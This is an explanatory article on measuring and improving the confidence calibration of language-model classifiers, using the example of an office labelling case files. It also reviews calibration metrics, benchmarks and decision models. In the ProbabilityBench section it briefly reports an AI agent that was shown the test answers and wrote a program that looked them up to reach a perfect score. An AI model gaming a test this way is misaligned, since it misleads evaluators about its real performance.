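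*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) defines the quantity that sampling estimates as the probability that a new response gives the same answer. This differs from the probability that the answer is right, although the two rose together in the paper's tests of nine reasoning models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same wrong answer to the asthma case 25 times, so sampling would have assigned that answer a confidence of 1.

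Each sample requires another run, and a handful of samples gives a coarse estimate. If a model chooses "Present" for a file 90% of the time, the probability that five runs all return "Present" is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it chooses "Present" 70% of the time, that probability is still 17%.

Zollo and colleagues reduce the computation needed by sampling only two responses per case on a batch of cases without reference labels. A single pair is little evidence of how consistent the model is on that case, but the share of matching pairs among many cases with a similar token probability estimates its consistency on such cases. The office can then convert the token probability of a single response to each new file into an estimate of consistency. The method improved calibration on mathematics and general questions.

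### Asking the model whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had models check their own answers. Their prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence comes from the probabilities of the two options, rescaled as before:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The confidence numbers were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated when it contained twenty. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

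The true-or-false check normally requires the model to read the whole question and response again. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) instead added the true-or-false question to the end of the original response. This cut the extra tokens by 88% with about the same calibration.

A more basic problem is that whatever caused a model's wrong answer may also make the model accept it. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using stated confidence instead of the true-or-false format. They inserted an answer into a model's reply and had the model write only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they gave it a lower one. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer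 about as much confidence as the correct one. These were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Self-judgement probably adds less for labels than for written answers, because asking the model whether "opioids: Present" is true is nearly the same as asking it for the label.

### Stated confidences take only a few values

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these methods, except self-judgement, on four classification tasks. In one, the open model Qwen3-32B labelled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and gave more than half of the sentences exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence values clustered in the same way, as did those of both models with extended reasoning.

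This limits where an office can set a threshold. If it sent the least confident 23.6% of sentences to a person, it would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. At the next available threshold, it would have to send 39.7%.

Clustering also distorts a common way of scoring confidence. The evaluator defers the least confident cases, measures accuracy on the rest, and averages this accuracy over every possible share of deferred cases. With few distinct values, only a few points on the curve correspond to real thresholds. Many researchers connect them with straight lines, and by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every case is deferred. If most files have the same top confidence, the last line climbs towards 100% even though no threshold could produce that improvement. Merdjanovska and colleagues use steps instead, holding accuracy constant until the next real threshold. The change reversed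 much of the ranking for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Tokens used, relative to the label alone | Score with straight lines | Score with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 4.0× | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7× | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 2.3× | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 6.8× | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Label-token probability | 1.0× | 0.723 | 0.723 |

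Sampling agreement fell from first place to last, with a score not far above the 0.652 for random confidence numbers. The change made no difference to label-token probabilities because they take so many values.

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose uses the probabilities of the digits in a stated confidence. A model that writes "95" may also have given some probability to 8 as the first digit. Averaging over all the digits it could have written gives:

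confidence in % = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*), for *d* from 0 to 9

Suppose the model writes 95%. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, the first sum is 87. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the second sum is 4, and the confidence becomes 91% instead of 95%. The formula is approximate because the service gives probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit the model wrote.

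This produced at least 630 different values on each task, compared with at most 12 for plain stated confidence. The score with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736 at no extra cost, slightly above the average of four stated confidences. On the film reviews, the office could reach 98% accuracy by deferring 28.1% of sentences.

Most of the gain seems to come from having more thresholds, because AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. An office can get some of this benefit by choosing at random among tied cases. The published figures imply about 7 errors among the roughly 140 sentences between the two original thresholds. Sending a random 23 of those sentences to a person would bring expected accuracy to 98% on the sentences not deferred, with about 26% deferred in total. Averaging over digits also requires token probabilities, so it doesn't help offices whose service returns only text and which therefore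 rely on stated confidence.

### Which method looks better depends on the measurement

Researchers have disagreed about whether stated confidence is better than token probability. Kim and Kang show that the way a study reads the token probability can decide the result of that comparison. They had five open models each answer four sets of questions. When they read each answer's token probability, they changed only the text before the answer and kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed.

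The average token probability was 0.149 when only the question came before the answer, and 0.732 when the prompt that had originally produced the answer was used. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. So on average, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did with the question alone, but worse with the original prompt. Which of the two ranked answers better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes too large to be sampling noise.

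Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short answer. Without that instruction, a model would probably begin a full sentence, so it would assign a short answer a low probability even when that answer is right.

Fixed labels reduce the problem. When the models chose among lettered options, the same method was always better for ranking, but the calibration gap still changed a lot for one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B. A threshold that an office chooses under one prompt may therefore not work under another.

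### How training changes the signal

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The two stages reward different probabilities. Suppose that for a certain kind of file "Present" is right 80% of the time, and the model gives it probability *p*. Training on text or on labelled examples maximises the average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

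0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*)

This is highest at *p* = 0.8, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is:

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

This is highest at *p* = 1, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on models built to return probabilities, predicts that training with such a reward will produce overconfidence.

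Training on human preferences has a similar effect, but an early test suggested that it was easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked badly calibrated until they raised its temperature to 2.5. This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales them to sum to 1, so probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this adjustment could not fix.

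Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues examined the newer kind of training in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained three Qwen3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples per task. One version learned from labelled examples and gave its label directly. Another learned by reinforcement and reasoned in writing first. Confidence was the probability of the label token. These are the results for the largest model, with the calibration gap in percentage points:

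| Version | Content moderation: accuracy | Gap | Common-sense questions: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.8% | 17.3 | 80.5% | 16.8 |
| Labelled examples | 88.1% | 3.9 | 81.3% | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.8% | 10.7 | 83.8% | 14.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with repair | 88.5% | 7.1 | 82.4% | 10.6 |

Across all models and tests, models trained with reinforcement learning were about 3 points more accurate than those trained on labelled examples, but far more overconfident. The models were already overconfident before this training, and reinforcement learning did little to reduce it. Only the reinforcement-trained versions reasoned before answering, so these differences may not be due to the training method alone.

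Further experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning is a large part of the explanation. They sampled 64 responses per question from the original models. Whether or not the label was right, its token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of responses, depending on the model and task. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the model already produces, and hardly any of these had moderate confidence.

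They then replaced the model's reasoning on one case with its reasoning from another case that had ended in a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that after written reasoning, the label token only repeats the conclusion the reasoning has already stated. If the reasoning ends with "so opioids are present", "Present" is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was.

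Merdjanovska and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on lowered the AUROC of its label-token probabilities from 0.623 to 0.529, close to guessing, but hardly changed the AUROC of its stated confidence.

To reduce the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, Yaldiz and colleagues still train the reasoning with reinforcement learning but train the label token separately. The training target is a probability of 1 for the model's label if it is right, and an equal probability for every label if it is wrong. This reduced the gap in all their tests, usually with little loss of accuracy.

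The targets are not fully calibrated, though. With two labels, a model that is right on 80% of similar cases would learn a confidence of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. It would still be overconfident by 0.1, half as much as a model that always gives 1. This remaining overconfidence could help explain why the repaired model still had a larger gap in content moderation than the model trained on labelled examples.

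Other researchers train a confidence that is separate from the label:

- *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives separate rewards to the tokens that contain the reasoning and those that state the confidence.
- *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two special tokens and trains their relative probability to serve as the confidence.
- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains the model to state suitable confidences on both right and wrong responses, but to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones.

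*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that rewarding calibration alone may encourage a model to answer wrongly so that its confidence is accurate. For example, a model that always gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would be perfectly calibrated.

An office that can't retrain its model can estimate confidence from the reasoning as well as the final answer. Ma and colleagues did this by averaging the token probabilities over the whole response. When Llama 3.1 8B solved school mathematics problems with 82% accuracy, this reduced the calibration gap from 0.166, using only the final answer, to 0.053. On a harder set, where the model was right only 35% of the time, the gap was still 0.457. Fluent text gets high token probabilities even when the answer is wrong, so the good result on the easier set may be partly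 luck. The study tested only mathematics.

### How a model computes a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the ideas that a stated confidence is simply a report of the token probabilities or that the model works it out when prompted for it. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the researchers could read and change the internal values, called activations, at each token and layer.

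Changing the model's activations at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the confidence it later stated, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. The model processes this line break before it reaches the request for a confidence rating. The same kind of change had its strongest effect in layers 30 to 35 when made at the last token before the rating, and had no effect at the token right after the line break.

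To check that the activations at the line break carried confidence and not just the content of the answer, they copied those activations from one question to another. The model's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer fell when the copied activations came from a low-confidence answer, but not when they came from another high-confidence answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between tokens. When the last token before the rating could not draw on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When it could not draw on the line break after the answer, up to 21% changed. So the model seems to assess the answer as soon as it has written it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked. These effects are modest, so other routes probably contribute too, and they describe this one as dominant but not exclusive. They found broadly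 similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The separate assessment is not necessarily better at identifying errors, since Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Because the two measures overlap little, an office that can get both may find more errors by combining them than by using one alone.

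## Measuring whether confidence matches the facts

However an office gets its confidence numbers, it can check them in the same way. It takes labels whose reference answers it knows, groups those with similar confidence, and counts how many in each group are right. The result is called a reliability table. Here is one for 200 imaginary files:

| Confidence | Files | Labels that are right | Share right | Gap |
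|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The labels marked 0.9 are overconfident by 10 percentage points, and the labels marked 0.6 are calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE), the "calibration gap" of the previous section, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of files in each group:

ECE = Σ (files in group / all files) × |average confidence − share right| = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

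Suppose a second classifier produces the same 200 labels but gives every one a confidence of 0.70. Since 140 of the 200 are right, its ECE is zero. That is better than the first classifier's ECE, but identical confidences don't help the official decide which files to recheck. With the first classifier, rechecking the 100 files marked 0.6 would catch 40 of the 60 errors, compared with about 30 if the official rechecked 100 files at random.

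The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

A lower score is better. For the first classifier, the 80 right labels marked 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.81 each. The 60 right labels marked 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 40 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 41, and dividing by 200 gives 0.205. The second classifier scores 0.21, so it now ranks slightly behind the first.

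The score is the sum of two parts, a split that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits to Murphy. One part is the average squared gap in the reliability table, which measures calibration. The other is the average of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share right in each group, and it is low when the groups separate right labels from wrong ones. The first classifier scores 0.005 + 0.200 and the second 0 + 0.210. Changing the first classifier's 0.9s to 0.8s would remove the 0.005, but changing the second's confidence values in this way would not improve its score, because its calibration part is already 0.

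AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right labels above wrong ones. The first classifier's labels form 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher confidence in 3,200 of these pairs, and the two tie in 4,000. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the second classifier. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't reveal overconfidence. A method that is good at ranking may not be good at calibration, and vice versa. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared more than ten ways of estimating the confidence of six open reasoning models. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different methods.

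### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If a label has a probability *p* of being right and the classifier states *q*, the expected Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the Brier score is proper. ECE is not, because a classifier can get a perfect score by reporting its average accuracy every time. The absolute difference |*q* − *y*| isn't proper either. When *p* = 0.8, reporting *q* = 1 gives an expected difference of 0.20, which is lower than the 0.32 from reporting *q* = 0.8.

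The other common proper rule is log loss, which averages −log *c* for each right label and −log(1 − *c*) for each wrong one. The two imaginary classifiers score 0.609 and 0.611, so they rank in the same order as before. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A wrong label at 0.9 confidence scores 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.3 under log loss. At 0.999 the scores are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 1 they are 1 and infinity, so testers usually cap probabilities just below 1.

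Log loss is a good choice if the office plans to act without review on labels with confidence above 0.99. However, it is very sensitive to mistakes in the reference labels, since one wrong label can give a correct, confident classification a very large penalty.

Neither score can be interpreted without knowing how hard the task is. The term *p*(1 − *p*) remains even when every probability is exactly right, so a Brier score of 0.2 can be good on a hard task and poor on an easy one. A useful baseline is *a*(1 − *a*), the Brier score the classifier would get by always stating its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence.

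### Bins and small samples

In practice, confidence numbers usually take many values, so the tester must group them into ranges, called bins. Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose 100 labels have a confidence of 0.81 and 89 are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.89 and 81 are right. Both confidence numbers are off by 0.08. But in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins and understates the error when confidence varies continuously.

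By contrast, small samples tend to raise ECE. In a bin of 20 labels that each have an 80% chance of being right, 16 will be right on average, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. If 200 labels are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier will have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. With 2,000 labels, the average falls to about 0.02.

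The office can estimate this effect for its own sample by assuming the stated confidences are exactly right, drawing random results from them a thousand times, and calculating ECE each time. If the observed ECE is well within the range of simulated values, the test gives no evidence of miscalibration.

### Rare classes and subgroups

An average over all files can also hide severe miscalibration in the files that matter most. The classifier in the office with 10,000 files flagged 670 of them, and 180 of the flags were right. Suppose it gives every flag a confidence of 0.90 and every unflagged file 0.998. The unflagged labels are calibrated, since 99.8% of them are right. Only 27% of the flags are right, so their confidence is 63 percentage points too high. But because flags make up under 7% of the files, the ECE is just 0.04.

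The Brier score is also about 0.04, which is worse than the 0.02 for the program that answers "no" for every file with a confidence of 0.98. If the office replaced the 0.90 on each flag with 0.27, the classifier's Brier score would fall to 0.015, better than the program's. The simplest way to catch this overconfidence in the flags is to make separate reliability tables for flagged and unflagged files.

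Confidence can also match accuracy overall but be wrong for one group of people. Suppose a model labels 1,000 files with a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of the labels are right. It labels 738 of the 900 files written in English correctly (82%), but only 62 of the 100 files translated from Spanish. The confidence of 0.8 is correct for the office as a whole but 18 points too high for the Spanish-speaking families. A test with only ten translated files could easily miss this problem. If six labels were right, the 95% interval for accuracy would be 31% to 83%, which includes 80%. The office would have to sample extra files from the smaller group.

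In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether 9,852 texts, most of them written by AI, contained a particular type of error. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence was 0.18 above its accuracy overall, but 0.31 above it when the question was whether an answer conflicted with a supplied source text. On that question, the model was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

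Five of the six were decision models, which return probabilities over options supplied by the caller and write no text. Among these, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. So a good calibration figure from somebody else's data is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on this office's files. The datasets differed in length, in how people had labelled them and in the type of error, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the variation.

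### Exact probabilities in simulated worlds

A reliability table checks averages over groups, so it can't show whether 0.8 was the right probability for the father's file. Learning whether he uses opioids wouldn't settle this either, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. To measure the true probability, the official would need to count how many parents use opioids among many with exactly the same file, but there is only one such father. Asking several experts about him would measure how often experts disagree, not how likely he is to use opioids.

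*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented cases. In its peer-review world, a program randomly gives an imaginary research paper one of three levels for each of eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity. It adds up the levels using fixed weights, then adds a hidden random adjustment. The program accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious flaw in validity. It then describes the visible qualities in a short memo, using a fixed phrase for each. Because Dai and colleagues chose every probability in the program, they can calculate the exact chance of acceptance for any memo.

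For example, one memo describes a theoretical paper with little novelty but a sound argument, strong evidence and clear writing. The published weights give it a score of 12.0. The adjustment is a whole number, so the paper is accepted unless the adjustment is negative. The adjustment is zero with probability 0.72 and positive with probability 0.14, so the exact chance of acceptance is 0.86.

In the credit-risk world, a company defaults if its resources fall short of its obligations. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but leaves out its cash reserves and the loan repayments due soon. There is about an 11% chance that its reserves are small and its repayments large, in which case it almost always defaults. Rarer combinations bring the total chance of default to 12.3%.

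These probabilities also set a limit on accuracy. The best possible label for the first memo is "accept", and it will be wrong 14% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all cases:

Bayes error = average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

The Bayes error is 9.1% for peer review when the memos omit novelty, and 10.8% for credit risk when they omit cash reserves. No classifier given only these memos can have a lower error rate in the long run. If the memos include all eight factors, the limits fall to 3.4% and 2.6%. An office whose classifier is already close to its Bayes error would gain more from more complete files than from a better model.

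Dai and colleagues compared 16 models on the memos with one hidden factor. They gave each model 25 example memos with their outcomes, then asked for probabilities on 900 new memos per world. The score was the extra log loss caused by stating *q* when the true probability is *p*, known as the KL divergence:

KL = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

It is zero when *q* equals *p*. For the paper with a true probability of 0.86, an answer of 0.95 would score 0.059.

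No model was best in every world. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in credit risk. Eight of the 16 models were decision models. The cheapest of these, Perplexity Decider, cost $0.02 per million input tokens, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cost $2. Across these two worlds and a third about AI agents leaking secrets, there were 14 results that no other model beat on both price and KL, and ten of them came from decision models.

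Dai and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that giving a model more of them sometimes made its probabilities worse. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the average KL of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203. The average KL of GPT-5.6 Luna, which writes text, worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. The published figures imply that ignoring the memos and giving every paper the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna's score after 50 examples. In credit risk, both models improved with more examples.

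Dai and colleagues knew the exact probabilities, so they could also test the measurement methods. When they used observed outcomes to estimate calibration error across dozens of overlapping subgroups, even the true probabilities appeared miscalibrated at every sample size they tried. Two standard estimates of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, were often too high, even with 4,000 cases. An office therefore can't easily find out how close its classifier is to that limit.

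Accuracy clearly above the limit is a warning sign. When the researchers let an AI agent see the test answers, it wrote a credit-risk program that looked them up and scored 100%. The program's accuracy measured against the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the best possible accuracy of 97.5%.

ProbabilityBench's memos are much tidier than a caseworker's notes, and its rules are invented, so a model has to infer them from a few examples. A model may have a high KL divergence because it learned the rule badly, but it might still give sensible probabilities for familiar kinds of files.

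### How well calibrated current models are

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. These are some of the results, with a last column calculated from each accuracy:

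| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

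ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because it had the lowest Brier score before rounding. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy and ranking, and on ECE the volunteer was best and GPT-5 was level with Claude. With 200 questions, ECE differences this small could easily be chance. The volunteer's confidence numbers were the most useful relative to accuracy, because they halved the Brier score that a constant number would have given. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were useless by this standard, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were worse than useless.

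The models in that test are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. The test by Liu and colleagues is closest to an office's task because it asks for yes/no labels. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its judgments, and those judgments included 69% of its errors. Its average confidence was 0.16 above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157. An official who rechecked only the labels with confidence below 0.9 would miss more than two thirds of the errors.

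Models differ a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models questions about a set of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. But of the 20 answers it gave 80% to 89% confidence, only 13 were right. The 123 answers come from three runs on just 41 questions. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

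The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on harder material. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images. All eight were overconfident, by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 for the worst model. By contrast, a decision model can be almost exactly calibrated. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the decision model Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90. Those probabilities averaged 0.982, and 98.3% of the answers were right. However, Liu and colleagues found Jev mildly overconfident on their task.

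Recent models' stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even where the confidence levels themselves are inaccurate. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents analyse decades of satellite data, and the stated confidence of the six most accurate models had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 0.79. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous texts. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. That cutoff evidently selects good answers, but the 87% doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 is calibrated, because many of those answers may have had a stated confidence far above 25%.

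Confidence scores can also fail to rank correct labels above incorrect ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could judge an author's age from a piece of writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was negative for three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A label's confidence was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether it was right.

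### Forecasts of success on open problems

The most extreme recent example of overconfidence comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, choosing only ones it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because somebody had already solved them or because the statement was defective. These are the results for the other 87:

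| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine, a rate of 0.103. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof.

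The model ranked the problems much better than it estimated its chances of solving them. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because several of the solved problems were closely related and were solved with the same argument.

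The model also chose the problems itself, and the gap might have been smaller if someone else had chosen them. If a model's estimates are noisy, a search for problems with high estimates will collect many that it has overrated. A calibrated forecaster would still pass the test, because it would solve 60% of the problems it rated at 60%.

The mathematical forecasts don't show that a confidence of 0.6 on a case file really means 0.1. They concerned work the model had not yet done, while a classifier gives its confidence after reading the file and choosing a label. A classifier also handles many similar cases, so the office can compare its confidence with known answers, whereas nobody had a record of the model's success on comparable conjectures.

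Models can still be overconfident when they assess finished work. In *AgentTime* (2026), models wrote software and then estimated their own scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, by more than 10 points. An office that lowered both models' estimates would therefore make Claude Opus 5's less accurate.

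## Models that return probabilities instead of text

A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns only a probability for each option. An office that classifies files with an ordinary language model has to extract a confidence number from a system built to generate text.

The start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 15 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) presented it as the first "System One" model, named after the psychological term for fast, automatic thinking. Almeida founded TypeSafe after helping to develop the methods behind ChatGPT at OpenAI.

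Competitors released similar products within weeks. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) adds Microsoft's Decision-1. OpenAI built its service with GPT-6 Luna, one of its general-purpose models. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) advertises decisions up to ten times faster than Luna's ordinary replies.

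### One request and its reply

*Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces an example from TypeSafe's quick-start page. A customer writes that connecting an account with Stripe, a payment service, has failed for three days, that this is costing sales, and that help is needed as soon as possible. The question is which team should handle the message, and the caller offers three options. Jev returns:

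| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| technical | 0.840 |
| billing | 0.159 |
| sales | 0.001 |

The same request contains two more questions. One is whether the message conveys urgency, and Jev gives "yes" a probability of 0.999. The other is how frustrated the customer is, from 0 (calm) to 2 (furious), and Jev returns 1.035, an average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. The request's three questions cover the only three types in TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*: a choice among options, a score on a scale, and a yes/no question.

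The reply also includes a "confidence" of 0.596 for the first answer, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the answer is right. Jev's probability that "technical" is right is 0.840. The "confidence" measures how concentrated the three probabilities are, and it would be 0 if they were all equal. To within rounding, it is 1 minus the ratio of their entropy, a standard measure of spread, to the largest entropy possible with three options. An office that accepts only answers with a probability above 0.8 would reject this one if it used the "confidence" instead.

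### From scores to probabilities

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, describe the calculation. The model gives each option *i* a score *z*ᵢ, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), summed over the options supplied

Scores of 6.73, 5.07 and 0 would give almost exactly the probabilities in the table. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities.

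The probabilities always sum to 1 over the caller's list, even if the right answer isn't on it. If a job applicant wrote to the same address, at least one of the three teams would still get a probability of a third or more. Adding an "unclear" option helps only if the model chooses it. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García (2026) gave Jev 162 questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct option, and Jev chose it for 10.5% of them. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, chose it for 8.6%.

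This calculation is older than Jev. An ordinary language model also uses softmax to turn its scores for all the tokens it knows into probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities of "Present" and "Absent" to sum to 1, which gave 0.90 for the father's file, is equivalent to applying softmax to those two tokens' scores alone.

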